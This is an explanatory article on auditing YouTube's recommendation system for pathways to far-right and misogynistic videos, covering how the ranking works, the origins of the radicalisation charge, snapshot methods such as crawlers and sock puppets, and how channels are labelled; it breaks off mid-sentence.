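# Auditing YouTube's recommendations for pathways to extremist and misogynistic videos

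## What is the recommendation graph, and why was YouTube accused of radicalising viewers?

YouTube is Google's video-sharing service and has more than two billion logged-in users a month. Its recommender system, the software that predicts what each user will want to watch, chooses many of the videos they see. Since 2018, journalists, academics and a former YouTube engineer have accused this software of radicalising viewers, which YouTube denies. These critics say the software leads people, one suggestion at a time, from ordinary videos about politics or self-improvement towards white nationalism and hatred of women.

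Researchers outside the company have tried to test the charge with audits. An audit feeds the software known inputs (a starting video, a fresh browser, an account with a certain viewing history) and records the output, without examining the software's inner workings. The output is usually part of the *recommendation graph*, a network whose nodes are videos or channels and whose arrows run from each one to those YouTube recommends beside it. Interpreting the graph requires some knowledge of where YouTube makes recommendations and how it picks them.

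### Where the recommendations appear

YouTube's help page lists several places where it recommends videos. The homepage shows signed-in viewers a personalised mix of recommendations, subscriptions and news, though people who have switched off their watch history and have no significant past viewing get little more than a search bar and a menu. The Up next panel, which many audits call the sidebar, appears while a video is playing and suggests what to watch next. The Shorts player shows a personalised stream of short vertical videos. YouTube also personalises some shelves on channel pages and on pages about topics such as music or shopping. Autoplay starts another video when one ends, and Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022) point out in *Systematic review*, a survey of 23 studies of YouTube's recommendations, that it is on by default.

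Early audits also used a list that YouTube's current description of its recommendations doesn't mention. Channel pages used to carry "related channels", which YouTube's recommender chose, and "featured channels", which the channel's owner chose, often to promote a friend. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) followed both lists to find channels to study for *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, the first large audit of the radicalisation charge.

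Estimates of how much YouTube viewing comes from recommendations depend on whether they measure views or watch time. Yesilada and Lewandowsky cite a figure of 30% of views. In a talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, a speaker from YouTube said recommendations account for "a large majority" of watch time.

### How YouTube picks them

YouTube has billions of videos, too many to examine closely each time somebody opens the app, so it chooses recommendations in two stages. *Candidate generation* uses fast methods to narrow the catalogue to a few hundred videos. *Ranking* then scores and orders those videos with a larger, slower neural network. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes this design and is one of the few public accounts of the system from inside Google.

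The accusation depends largely on what the score measures. According to a company blog post, YouTube at first ranked videos by popularity. It later relied on clicks, but realised in 2011 that people often clicked on a promising title and got a video they didn't expect. In 2012 it added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%.

By 2016 YouTube's ranking network was predicting expected watch time. It used weighted logistic regression, according to the computer scientist Adrian Colyer's summary of the paper, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). Suppose YouTube shows a thumbnail N times, k viewers click, and the i-th of them watches for T_i minutes. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, k/(N − k). The weighted version multiplies each click by the minutes watched, so it estimates (T_1 + … + T_k)/(N − k), which is close to the average minutes watched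 per showing when clicks are rare. With made-up numbers, a video that 10 in 100 viewers click and watch for one minute scores 10/90, or about 0.11. A video that only 4 in 100 click but watch for ten minutes scores 40/96, or about 0.42, so it ranks higher.

That formula favours whatever holds people's attention, regardless of what a video argues. The critics suspected that extreme videos hold attention best.

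Google's next major paper, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), describes a ranking network that predicts several behaviours at once. These include signs of engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and signs of satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. A formula multiplies the predictions together, using weights that engineers tune by hand. Several methods supply the candidate videos. One matches the topic of the current video, another finds videos that people have often watched together with it, and a third uses the viewer's own history.

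The same paper describes a feedback loop. A viewer may click on a video only because it was at the top of the list, and the next version of the network learns from that click and puts the video at the top again. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network to estimate how much of each click was due to position, so that the main network could learn from the rest. They still called the wider problem an open question. A loop like this could lead a viewer towards extreme videos without anyone at YouTube intending it, but it could just as easily reinforce recommendations of cookery videos.

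YouTube has kept the two-stage design but rebuilt parts of it since 2019, so an audit from that year describes a system that has partly changed. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, report that a model from Google's Gemini family of language models now helps to generate candidates. YouTube gives each video a short code, and the model uses a viewer's recent history (roughly the last 100 videos, in their experiments) to generate the codes of videos the person may want next. It spreads its suggestions more widely than the older model did, with 2.6 times as many different long videos, and 13 times as many different Shorts, making up 95% of impressions. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens are All You Need*, describe separate ranking models for the homepage and for the page on which a video plays. Both use the viewer's history, but only the second also uses the video now playing.

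### A graph of four videos

Four imaginary videos can illustrate the recommendation graph. Video A is a television report on immigration, B is a podcast interview with a contrarian psychologist, C is a commentator's attack on feminism and open borders, and D is a lecture by a white nationalist. YouTube recommends only B beside A, A and C beside B, B and D beside C, and A and C beside D. If each video is drawn as a dot and each recommendation as an arrow, the graph has four dots and seven arrows.

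No arrow runs from A to D, so a study that looked only at the recommendations beside news reports would find no white nationalism. But a viewer can get from A to D in three clicks. A viewer who chose at random each time would have a one in four chance of doing so, since the step to B is certain and the steps to C and then D each have even odds. Arrows run in one direction, so the arrow from D to A does not take viewers the other way. An arrow shows that YouTube recommends a video, whether or not anyone has clicked on the recommendation.

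Real graphs are also harder to map because of *personalisation*, the adjustment of recommendations to an account's or browser's past behaviour. In its advice to creators, YouTube describes a system that considers device, time of day and past habits and makes the experience "unique" for everyone. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes a YouTube director as saying, "Each viewer gets a different ranking." The software assembles that ranking when the person opens the app, so strictly there is a separate graph for each viewer at each moment. Researchers can hold the viewer fixed by using a browser with no history, or an automated account with a history they have prepared, and map what that viewer would get.

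How much a recommendation graph misses by ignoring viewers' histories depends on the part of the site. According to YouTube's help page, the current video is the main signal for what to play next, so two people who watch the same clip may well see similar lists. On the homepage, the main signal is watch history, and there is no current video for an arrow to start from. Most of the early evidence concerns viewers with no watch history. Yesilada and Lewandowsky found that only four of the 23 studies they reviewed had tried to account for personalisation, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues state that their study did not.

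### The channels and the meaning of radicalisation

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues sorted political channels into three groups, and much of the later work has kept the group names. The *Intellectual Dark Web* consists of academics, podcasters and commentators who discuss contested subjects, such as race and IQ or biological differences between men and women, without necessarily holding extreme views. The audit put Joe Rogan's and Jordan Peterson's channels in this group. The *Alt-lite* consists of nationalists who disavow white supremacy but often entertain ideas close to it, such as the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory about the displacement of white populations. The audit's list includes Paul Joseph Watson's channel in this group. The *Alt-right* is openly white nationalist, and some of its members call for a state for whites only. Its channels were by far the smallest. The most popular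 one on the audit's list had 62 million views, compared with 727 million for the leading Alt-lite channel and about a billion for Rogan's.

The boundaries between the three groups are disputed, and the researchers kept the Alt-right label for the most extreme creators. They hypothesised that the two milder groups were gateways to the Alt-right.

The accusation of misogyny concerns the *manosphere*, a loose set of online communities of men hostile to feminism. It includes men's rights activists; pick-up artists, who trade techniques for seducing women; and *incels* (short for "involuntary celibates"), who blame women for their lack of relationships. The manosphere partly overlaps with the far right. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues mention Roosh V, a creator who started as a pick-up artist and later supported the Alt-right.

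Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take their definition of *radicalisation* from the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko. Functionally, it means "increased preparation for and commitment to intergroup conflict". An observer would see beliefs, feelings and behaviour change in ways that increasingly justify violence between groups and demand sacrifice for one's own group. An audit of recommendations cannot observe those changes, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use a stand-in and count people who consume more Alt-right content as radicalising. They defend this choice by arguing that Alt-right ideas promote conflict between groups and that some recent terrorists, including the Christchurch mosque attacker, had invoked them.

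The stand-in is reasonable for a population but less reliable for an individual, who may watch to argue, to report or to gawp. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) set a lower bar and measure it directly, counting any shift of opinion towards the extremes on a particular issue, such as the minimum wage. A person could radicalise by that standard and still be far from meeting McCauley and Moskalenko's.

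### Where the accusation came from

Guillaume Chaslot worked on the recommender as an engineer until Google fired him in 2013. The company cited his performance; he maintains that it was because he pushed too hard for changes. According to a web essay, *An enigmatic algorithm*, he told NBC News that YouTube had shut down a project because it performed worse on watch time. His account of the company's priorities ends in 2013, before the neural networks described in the 2016 paper. His other evidence came from a program that tracked which videos YouTube recommended most before the 2016 American election. The recommendations were much more likely to favour Trump, whether the program started from a video for Hillary Clinton or one for Donald Trump. This finding concerns slant, meaning how far left or right a video leans, and a pro-Trump video need not be extreme.

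The *Wall Street Journal* ran its own investigation in 2018 with Chaslot's help. It reported that YouTube often recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news, and anti-vaccine conspiracy videos to people who searched for the flu vaccine.

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci popularised the charge in a *New York Times* article. She had been watching Trump rallies for her research when YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account, watched videos of Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and was recommended left-wing conspiracy theories. The pattern seemed to hold outside politics, since videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism. YouTube, she wrote, "appears to constantly up the stakes", and she blamed its business of selling attention. Her evidence was what YouTube had recommended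 to her, and she did not publish a count of the recommendations that did not lead to more extreme videos, so nobody can tell how typical her experience was.

Later that year Rebecca Lewis, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, published a report on what she called the Alternative Influence Network, a group of about 65 political influencers on 81 channels, ranging from mainstream conservatives to open white nationalists. She linked them through their guest appearances. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of Joe Rogan interviewing the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who also debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer. A viewer who trusts one host meets the next as that host's guest. This is good evidence that pathways existed, but people created them by appearing together, and those appearances would have remained online even if YouTube had switched off every recommendation. They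 may also have shaped the recommendations, since audiences that follow guests from channel to channel produce the joint viewing patterns that the recommender learns from.

BuzzFeed News tried a more controlled version of Tufekci's experience. Its reporters searched for "us house of representatives" in a session with no viewing history or cookies, began with a PBS news clip and clicked the top Up Next suggestion eight times. YouTube then recommended videos from the *Atlantic*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that the Southern Poverty Law Center classes as an anti-immigrant hate group (the think tank denies promoting hate). The test shows that such paths could occur without personalisation, but one example cannot show how common they were.

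Only the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose, in June 2019, had material on what happened to a viewer's beliefs. He profiled Caleb Cain, a young man from West Virginia who began with self-help videos by the far-right commentator Stefan Molyneux, moved on to more extreme material and came to share much of its outlook. Cain handed over a viewing history of more than 12,000 videos, so the story did not rest on memory alone. But Cain said he had never accepted the most extreme ideas, such as Holocaust denial, and he later left the far right, partly by watching left-wing YouTubers. Roose chose him because he had radicalised, so we cannot tell from his history how many others saw the same suggestions and ignored them, or where Cain would have ended up without them. Yesilada and Lewandowsky make the same objection to the case of a Seattle man who killed his brother and whose "likes" on YouTube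 had moved from martial arts to the Alt-right. They write that such stories are anecdotes and do not amount to evidence about the recommender.

In its blog post, YouTube disputes the critics' premise that it benefits from extreme videos. It reports no sign that "borderline" videos, those that come close to breaking the site's rules, are more engaging on average than others. It also says that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted tabloid-style material. In 2019 it began to demote borderline videos as well. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from YouTube itself, and outsiders cannot check the data. Averages can also hide videos that bore or repel most people but are the best way to keep a few watching, and a personalised system is designed to find those few viewers.

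### Two claims and four links

The critics conflated filter bubbles with rabbit holes, which Liu and colleagues distinguish. A *filter bubble* is a run of recommendations that mostly match the viewer's existing views. In a *rabbit hole*, the software also responds to the viewer's preferences, but its recommendations become more extreme as the viewer follows them. If extremity is scored from 0 to 10, a conservative at 3 who receives videos at 3, 3, 4 and 3 is in a filter bubble, while one who receives 3, 4, 6 and 8 is in a rabbit hole. Many studies show only that recommendations respond to preferences. If an account that has watched white nationalist videos is recommended more of them, that shows a filter bubble, but it doesn't show how viewers come to watch such videos in the first place. Even the existence of filter bubbles is contested. Yesilada and Lewandowsky cite the media scholar Axel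 Bruns, who argues that social media users have, if anything, a more varied news diet than other people.

Either claim becomes an accusation of radicalising viewers only if four further things are true:

1. YouTube recommends the content to people who are not already devoted to it.
2. They click, or let autoplay run.
3. They would not have watched it otherwise.
4. Watching it changes their views.

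Recording recommendations is enough to test the first link, and most of the early evidence came from such recordings. Even a low rate could involve many people on a site with 2.1 billion monthly users. If one in 10,000 followed a path, that would be 210,000 people. Testing the second link requires data on real viewers, because an automated account clicks on whatever its programmer tells it to.

The third is harder because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A subscriber to an Alt-right channel who clicks on its latest video in the sidebar has followed a recommendation, but would probably have found the video anyway. Someone who had never heard of the channel might not have, yet a log of clicks records both cases the same way. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concede that it is challenging to separate the algorithm's past influence from other influences on viewers.

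Mapping recommendations cannot test the fourth link, which is whether the videos persuade viewers. Of the 23 studies that Yesilada and Lewandowsky reviewed, even those on "radicalising" content looked at whether viewers would encounter increasingly extreme videos, regardless of the effect on them. To find out whether the videos persuade, researchers have to ask viewers what they think before and after watching, and compare them with similar people who watched something else.

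## How do researchers take a snapshot of the graph?

Nobody outside Google can download the recommendation graph, so researchers record part of it, called a *snapshot*. They choose starting points, called *seeds*, and record what YouTube recommends from there over a few weeks or months. Much of what an audit finds depends on how researchers took the snapshot. The far-right audit by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues is a useful model because it followed all the usual steps.

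### Choosing the channels

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues first collected seed channels from an unofficial website about the Intellectual Dark Web, a report on the Alt-right and Alt-lite by the Anti-Defamation League (an American organisation that monitors extremism), and Rebecca Lewis's report for Data & Society. They labelled each channel twice, independently, and dropped it if the two labels differed.

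Then they expanded the list. They searched for several dozen keywords, mostly the names of well-known figures but also slogans such as "White Genocide", and looked through the first 200 English results for each. They also followed the links to related and featured channels from the channels they had already found, then repeated this with the new channels. One of the researchers, who had spent more than 50 hours watching these communities' videos, picked out the relevant channels for closer inspection.

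According to the lists in the paper's appendix, only 65 of the final 281 political channels were seeds. The other 216 came from YouTube's own search results and links. If a channel was added because YouTube recommended it beside another one, viewers can reach it through recommendations. A channel that never appears in search results or links could be included only as a seed. The snapshot therefore probably looks better connected than one built from an independent list would. It's hard to say by how much, because search results and channel owners' own links also added channels to the list.

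For comparison, the researchers added 68 media channels, which they found by looking up outlets listed on the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. They left out some channels with more than 15,000 videos because they could not retrieve every video. That probably removed some of the biggest news broadcasters.

### From raw recommendations to weighted arrows

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recorded the recommendations using crawlers, programs that open web pages and copy the links. They ran the crawlers in rounds between May and July 2019, copying all the recommended channels on each channel page and all the recommended videos on each video page. They collected 14,283 channel recommendations in 22 rounds, or about 650 a round, and 2,474,044 video recommendations in 19 rounds, or about 130,000 a round. The dataset contained 330,925 videos, so if the video total counts a recommendation each time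 it appeared, no round can have captured all the recommendations shown beside every video.

They repeated the rounds because YouTube does not show the same list every time. Suppose a crawler visits an imaginary podcast's channel page four times and finds three recommended channels on each visit:

| Round | Channels recommended |
|---|---|
| 1 | Psychologist, commentator, cookery |
| 2 | Psychologist, commentator, football |
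| 3 | Psychologist, white nationalist, cookery |
| 4 | Psychologist, commentator, cookery |

To merge the rounds, the researchers add up how often each channel appeared. The psychologist appeared four times, the commentator three times and the white nationalist once. The cookery and football channels are not on the researchers' list, so their four appearances go to a single catch-all node called "Other". To normalise, the researchers divide each count by the total for that page, here 12, so that the weights of the arrows leaving the podcast add up to 1:

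- psychologist: 4/12, or 0.33
- commentator: 3/12, or 0.25
- white nationalist: 1/12, or 0.08
- Other: 4/12, or 0.33

With a single visit, the white nationalist's weight would have been zero in three cases out of four and one third in the other. Rare recommendations are easy to miss even with many rounds. If YouTube shows a channel on a fraction p of visits, and the visits are independent, the chance of missing it in n rounds is (1 − p)^n. For a channel that appears on 5% of visits, the chance of missing it is 95% after one round and 32% after 22.

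In both of the audit's graphs, the nodes are channels. When YouTube recommended one video beside another, the researchers drew an arrow between the channels that had uploaded them. This makes the graph small enough to study, but it hides which videos' recommendations produced each arrow. An arrow towards an extreme channel could come from one unusually popular and fairly mild video.

The "Other" node was a serious problem in the video graph, where it received between 76% and 85% of the weight leaving each group of channels. The researchers therefore knew nothing about most of the recommended videos. Some may have been extreme, though most were probably about something else. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues later simulated viewers moving through the video graph, they did not allow them to enter "Other", which is equivalent to deleting the node and scaling up the remaining arrows. In the podcast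 example, the white nationalist's weight would rise from 0.08 to 0.125. With the real shares, the remaining weights grow to between four and seven times their original size on average. The researchers acknowledged that this made the video simulation less realistic, and they put more trust in the channel graph, where simulated viewers could enter "Other" and then stopped.

### A single pass

*How over is it?* (Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), an audit of incel videos, used a simpler design. Its seeds were about 6,500 videos linked on 19 incel-related Reddit forums and, as a control, 5,793 random videos linked across Reddit. The forums included r/IncelTears, which the researchers describe as possibly anti-incel, so the incel-related seeds were not necessarily videos that incels liked.

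For each video, the researchers requested the top ten recommendations through the YouTube Data API (application programming interface), which lets software request data without opening the website. They did this once, so an arrow in their graph shows that YouTube recommended a video but not how consistently. They left out videos without transcripts because their labelling method needed the text, so the graph doesn't show how often YouTube recommended those videos. The far-right audit instead assigned unknown destinations to "Other".

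The team collected recommendations for the videos from incel forums between 20 September and 4 October 2019, and for the control videos between 15 October and 1 November. If YouTube changed anything between the two periods, the change would look like a difference between the two sets of videos.

### What each method of collection captures

Recommendations from the Data API did not depend on the user. Papadamou and colleagues explain that the API keeps no watch history or cookies, and that its suggestions reflected the similarity between videos and their overall popularity with viewers. This made the data easy to collect and relatively easy to compare, but useless for studying personalisation. For this reason, *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), a study of abortion videos, used a scripted browser instead of the API.

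A logged-out browser loads the page a visitor would see, with the recommendations in the order YouTube displays them. These recommendations are also affected by factors the researcher may not want to capture, such as the computer's location or the pages it has just visited. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had their crawlers visit channels in random order to limit the effect of recently visited pages.

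To study personalisation, researchers can use a *sock puppet*, an automated account or browser that poses as a viewer, and give it a watch history. It can record the homepage as well as the sidebar, and researchers can run two puppets that differ in only one respect. The weakness is that a programmer invents the viewer. A puppet that watches only white nationalist videos for a week shows what YouTube recommends to such a viewer, but hardly any real people may watch that way.

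Researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that logs what YouTube shows them and what they click. This is the most informative method for finding out whether viewers follow recommendations. But an extension on a desktop browser doesn't record what the same person watches in the phone or television app. The volunteers also know they are being recorded, and the most avid viewers of extremist videos may be the least likely to sign up.

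Volunteers can also donate their watch histories. A history may go back years before the study began and cover every device on which the person was signed in. But it omits the recommendations the person ignored, so nobody can use Caleb Cain's history, for example, to reconstruct the graph he was moving through. Donors have to download the file and hand it over themselves because the Data API does not provide access to watch histories, according to Google's changelog for the API.

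### Place, time and chance

Recommendations differ between countries, so a snapshot from one place may not hold elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues routed their crawlers through three locations in the United States, two in Canada, one in Switzerland and one in Brazil. This makes the snapshot less dependent on any one place. But they merged all the rounds, so the weights are averages over four countries and don't describe what a viewer in any one of them would have seen.

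How much location matters probably depends on the scale. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) used sock puppets to test whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards videos in Russian. They got similar results in Bishkek, the capital, and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. When they repeated the audit in Algeria, where they may have expected to find French, YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran. The study concerns language, not extremism, but it suggests that an audit designed for one country may not suit another, even if the software works in both.

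Merging rounds also hides changes over time. If YouTube stopped recommending a channel in mid-June 2019, the far-right audit's graph would still contain an arrow to it, but a thinner one. Snapshots from different years are also hard to compare, because even basic measures get redefined. According to Google's changelog, since 31 March 2025 a Short has counted as viewed as soon as it starts playing, and in August 2026 Google announced the same rule for all formats. An audit that uses view counts to identify popular channels would get different results before and after these changes.

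A snapshot leaves out videos that were deleted before it was taken. Papadamou and colleagues gathered links that people had posted on Reddit between June 2005 and April 2019, but could use only videos that were still online. Since YouTube removes videos that break its rules, the missing ones presumably include some of the worst, so a later snapshot will tend to understate how harmful the site's recommendations used to be. Videos can also disappear after a crawler records the recommendation but before someone labels them.

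Finally, two identical browsers may get different recommendations at the same moment, because YouTube may be testing a change on some visitors, or for no reason an outsider can identify. Researchers need to measure this variation before they attribute a difference to anything else. Suppose two untrained browsers each receive 20 recommendations and have 14 in common. If a browser trained on far-right videos has 13 in common with an untrained one, the training has made almost no visible difference. Without comparing the two untrained browsers, researchers could mistake the seven recommendations that differ for an effect of the training. They usually address this by running several copies of every puppet, which multiplies the resources needed.

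### Is a logged-out browser free of personalisation?

Early audits often treated a logged-out browser as a neutral viewer. But Google collects data about people's visits to other websites through tools such as Google Analytics and embedded YouTube videos, and its privacy policy allows it to use these data to personalise recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) tested whether reading news on other websites changes what a logged-out visitor sees on YouTube.

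The researchers set up 100 sock puppets without logging them in to Google accounts. Each started with a fresh browser profile and watched one sports video, because YouTube's homepage showed no recommendations until a visitor had watched something. The researchers recorded the homepage as a baseline. Four groups of puppets then visited news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as extreme left, left, right or extreme right, each group drawing on 1,000 articles. A fifth group drew on 52,000 articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had tagged as misinformation, and a control group visited no articles. Each puppet outside the control group opened 20 random articles, accepted the cookie banners, scrolled and stayed for up to a minute, then returned to YouTube's homepage. The puppets repeated this routine daily for five days.

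The whole experiment ran in both Chrome and Brave. Chrome's default settings let Google follow a visitor from site to site, while Brave blocks that tracking. If the news articles affected YouTube through tracking, the effect should appear only in Chrome.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a language model to turn the title and transcript of each recommended video, and claims that PolitiFact had rated false, into lists of numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the videos and the claims, which is close to 1 when two texts have very similar content. After the puppets had read the news, similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome, with no such increase in Brave.

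This result is suggestive but small and preliminary. The paper gives no margin of error and doesn't report the six groups separately, so we can't tell whether the increase came from the puppets that had read misinformation. A video that debunks a false claim would also score as similar to it. Chouaki and colleagues have not yet analysed the political leaning of the recommendations, and they looked only at the homepage, where the viewer's past activity matters most.

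Still, the design shows that being logged out does not rule out personalisation. YouTube stored identifiers in the browser after a single sports video, and the puppets' homepages depended on that history from the start. A crawler that wipes its storage before each visit and opens only YouTube gives Google very little data for personalising recommendations. One that keeps its cookies for weeks, or that somebody also uses to browse the web, may be getting personalised recommendations without an account. Most of the early sidebar audits are probably not badly affected, because they gave Google no record of news reading.

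### What researchers can still collect

Researchers could not repeat either of the 2019 snapshots in the same way today. According to Google's changelog, the Data API stopped supporting requests for related videos on 7 August 2023, and no later entry up to August 2026 restores them. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) describes the change as the end of expanding from seed videos through the API. Google had already removed the settings for featured and related channels in May 2021, saying that YouTube itself no longer supported them. That rules out another channel graph like the one Horta Ribeiro and colleagues trusted most.

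The API still offers keyword search, so researchers can find seeds there and get the recommendations some other way. *MythTriage* (2025), an audit of myths about opioid addiction, used InnerTube, the internal interface behind YouTube's own website and apps. The audit started from 1,776 videos found by search and followed the top four recommendations from each video through five levels. This produced 342,707 links and 164,085 different videos. However, InnerTube is not an official service for researchers, and Google can change it without telling them.

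YouTube has a programme for academics that raises the limit on how much public information about videos they can request through the Data API, according to YouTube's *How it works*. It is open to students, research staff and faculty at accredited, non-profit universities in 60 countries, which leaves out most journalists and campaign groups. Because the data come through the API, the programme doesn't restore access to the related videos.

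Under YouTube's *Program Terms & Conditions*, researchers may create their own measures, such as a score for political polarisation. YouTube has no say over what they publish, though it asks for a copy seven days beforehand. But they may use the data only for topics that YouTube has approved or closely related ones, and may not pass it to anyone else, which makes it difficult for another team to check the work. They must also refresh the data every 30 days until they freeze it for the final analysis. This could be a problem for a study of extremist videos, because those are the videos most likely to disappear between refreshes.

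European law may eventually provide much better data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives researchers two routes to data, according to European Commission guidance (2025). Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can already see on the site. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that in that route's first year researchers encountered inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, and a national regulator, rather than the platform, decides on applications. For YouTube, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

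The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for paragraph 4. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can protect it, and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the European Union. The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, and mediation can take another 40 working days, so a disputed application could easily last more than six months. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal.

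The regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include data used to personalise recommendations, the results of tests of new features, and records of what individual users were shown. These records would include recommendations that people scrolled past, which donated histories lack, and would not be limited to people willing to install an extension. But Google's *Researcher Engagement* page describes the available YouTube data as information about videos, channels, comments and playlists, and doesn't mention recommendations. Under the regulation, such catalogues need not be complete and do not limit what researchers may request, so a team could still apply for recommendation data but would have to convince the regulator that it needed them.

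Shorts require a different method because the viewer swipes from one video to the next and never sees a list of recommendations. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, found that the Data API did not support Shorts, so they used a commercial scraping tool to find 500 Shorts about the South China Sea disputes and 500 on general subjects. They opened each one in a fresh browser with no login, cookies or history and scrolled through the next ten Shorts, which gave them 5,000 recommendations for each set.

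Cakmak and Agarwal compared still frames from the videos and found that the recommendations strayed further from the South China Sea seeds than from the general ones. This measures changes of subject, not whether the videos became more extreme. The method also produces only a single chain of ten for each seed rather than a full graph, with no alternatives at any step and no repeat run to show how much of the chain was chance. By the tenth Short, YouTube may also be reacting to how the browser has behaved since the first, including how long it stayed on each video, so an arrow from the ninth to the tenth may reflect the scrolling as much as the ninth video.

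## How is a video or channel judged extremist or misogynistic?

A snapshot records what YouTube recommends, but not whether it is extremist or misogynistic. Researchers have to judge that themselves, because there is no official list of such videos or channels. They have labelled whole channels by hand, scored videos by the politics of the people who share them, searched for telltale words and, more recently, used language models.

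### Labelling whole channels

In the far-right audit by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled every political channel that was not a seed. They were told to look at the channel's most popular videos, watch at least five minutes of its content in total, and search for the creator's name if that helped. They then classified each channel as Intellectual Dark Web, Alt-lite, Alt-right or none of these. They distinguished the Alt-lite from the Alt-right by whether a channel's nationalism was civic or racial. They agreed on about 76% of channels and settled the rest by discussion. The final list had 85 Intellectual Dark Web channels, 112 Alt-lite and 84 Alt-right.

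The team called this approach conservative because it gave channels on the border between the Alt-right and the Alt-lite the milder label, Alt-lite. But it also labeled doubtful cases between the Intellectual Dark Web and the Alt-lite as Alt-lite, the harsher of those two labels.

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), whose *Algorithmic Extremism* rejects most of the radicalisation charge, wanted finer categories. They also distrusted activist organisations' lists, citing disputes over the Anti-Defamation League, whose report had supplied some of the other team's seeds and definitions. Their 816 channels generally had more than 10,000 subscribers and devoted over 30% of their content to politics or cultural commentary. Ledwich, Zaitsev and a volunteer labelled each channel with up to four of 18 tags, which included "White Identitarian", "Conspiracy", "MRA" (men's rights activist) and "Anti-SJW" (critics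 of "social justice warriors", a label for feminists and similar campaigners). A tag counted only if at least two of the three labellers chose it. The labellers watched an average of more than 60 hours of video each.

Agreement was good for most tags but poor for some of the harshest, such as "Revolutionary" and "Provocateur". Ledwich and Zaitsev suggest that labellers hesitated to apply these without consistent evidence, and they concede that the whole scheme is partly subjective. Comparing the two studies shows how much depends on the scheme:

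| Creator | Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Ledwich and Zaitsev |
|---|---|---|
| Stefan Molyneux | Alt-lite | White Identitarian |
| Carl Benjamin ("Sargon of Akkad") | Alt-lite | Anti-SJW |
| Steven Crowder | Alt-lite | Provocateur |
| Joe Rogan | Intellectual Dark Web | Anti-SJW |
| Ben Shapiro | Intellectual Dark Web | Religious Conservative |

Molyneux's classification matters most here because Caleb Cain, the young man in the *New York Times* profile, started with his videos. The first scheme puts those videos one step away from the extreme category, but the second puts them in it, so under the second no recommendation could have led Cain there from a milder category.

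### Is the Intellectual Dark Web a gateway?

The mildest group of channels is the most disputed. Rebecca Lewis's report for Data & Society called these channels pathways to radicalisation. Members of the group replied that they were being attacked for discussing controversial subjects, and some publicly dismissed the report. Ledwich and Zaitsev partly side with the members by describing the group as "centrist".

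Horta Ribeiro and colleagues answer that belonging to the group does not make a channel extreme. They treat the gateway as a hypothesis about audiences, which they tested by identifying people who had commented only on milder channels in one period, then checking whether they later commented on Alt-right videos.

The paper's main result is that roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos. Among people who commented on just one or two Alt-right videos, 23.3% had earlier commented only on the Alt-lite and 7.6% only on the Intellectual Dark Web. The remaining 9% or so had presumably commented on both. Leaving out those who came from the Intellectual Dark Web alone would therefore cut the 40% figure to about 32%, and leaving out the mixed group as well would cut it to about 23%.

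The Intellectual Dark Web looks even less like a gateway when we follow commenters forward in time. Of those who commented only on Alt-lite channels in 2017, about 12% went on to comment on an Alt-right video. The figure was about 6% for the Intellectual Dark Web and about 5% for large media channels. The researchers acknowledge that people who commented only on the Intellectual Dark Web behaved more like the media channels' audience, but add that these people were becoming less important as a separate group because the Intellectual Dark Web's audience increasingly overlapped with the Alt-lite's.

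The comments support the claim that the Alt-lite was a gateway much better than they support the same claim about the Intellectual Dark Web. This difference depends partly on the labels, because the rule for doubtful cases moved channels from the Intellectual Dark Web to the Alt-lite. If those channels had audiences closer to the Alt-right, the rule made the Intellectual Dark Web look less like a gateway.

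### Scoring videos by who shares them

A channel label applies to every video on the channel, including those that don't fit it. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), which also used channel labels, gives the examples of an Alt-right channel that sometimes posts music videos and a science vlogger who occasionally talks about becoming an atheist. Channels can also change over time. The Golden One, one of the most popular channels on the Alt-right list, at first posted mostly videos about working out and video games.

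Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, therefore scored the left-right slant of individual videos. They collected tweets that linked to a video and checked which well-known partisans, or "landmarks", the authors of those tweets followed. If the authors followed L landmarks on the left and R on the right, then

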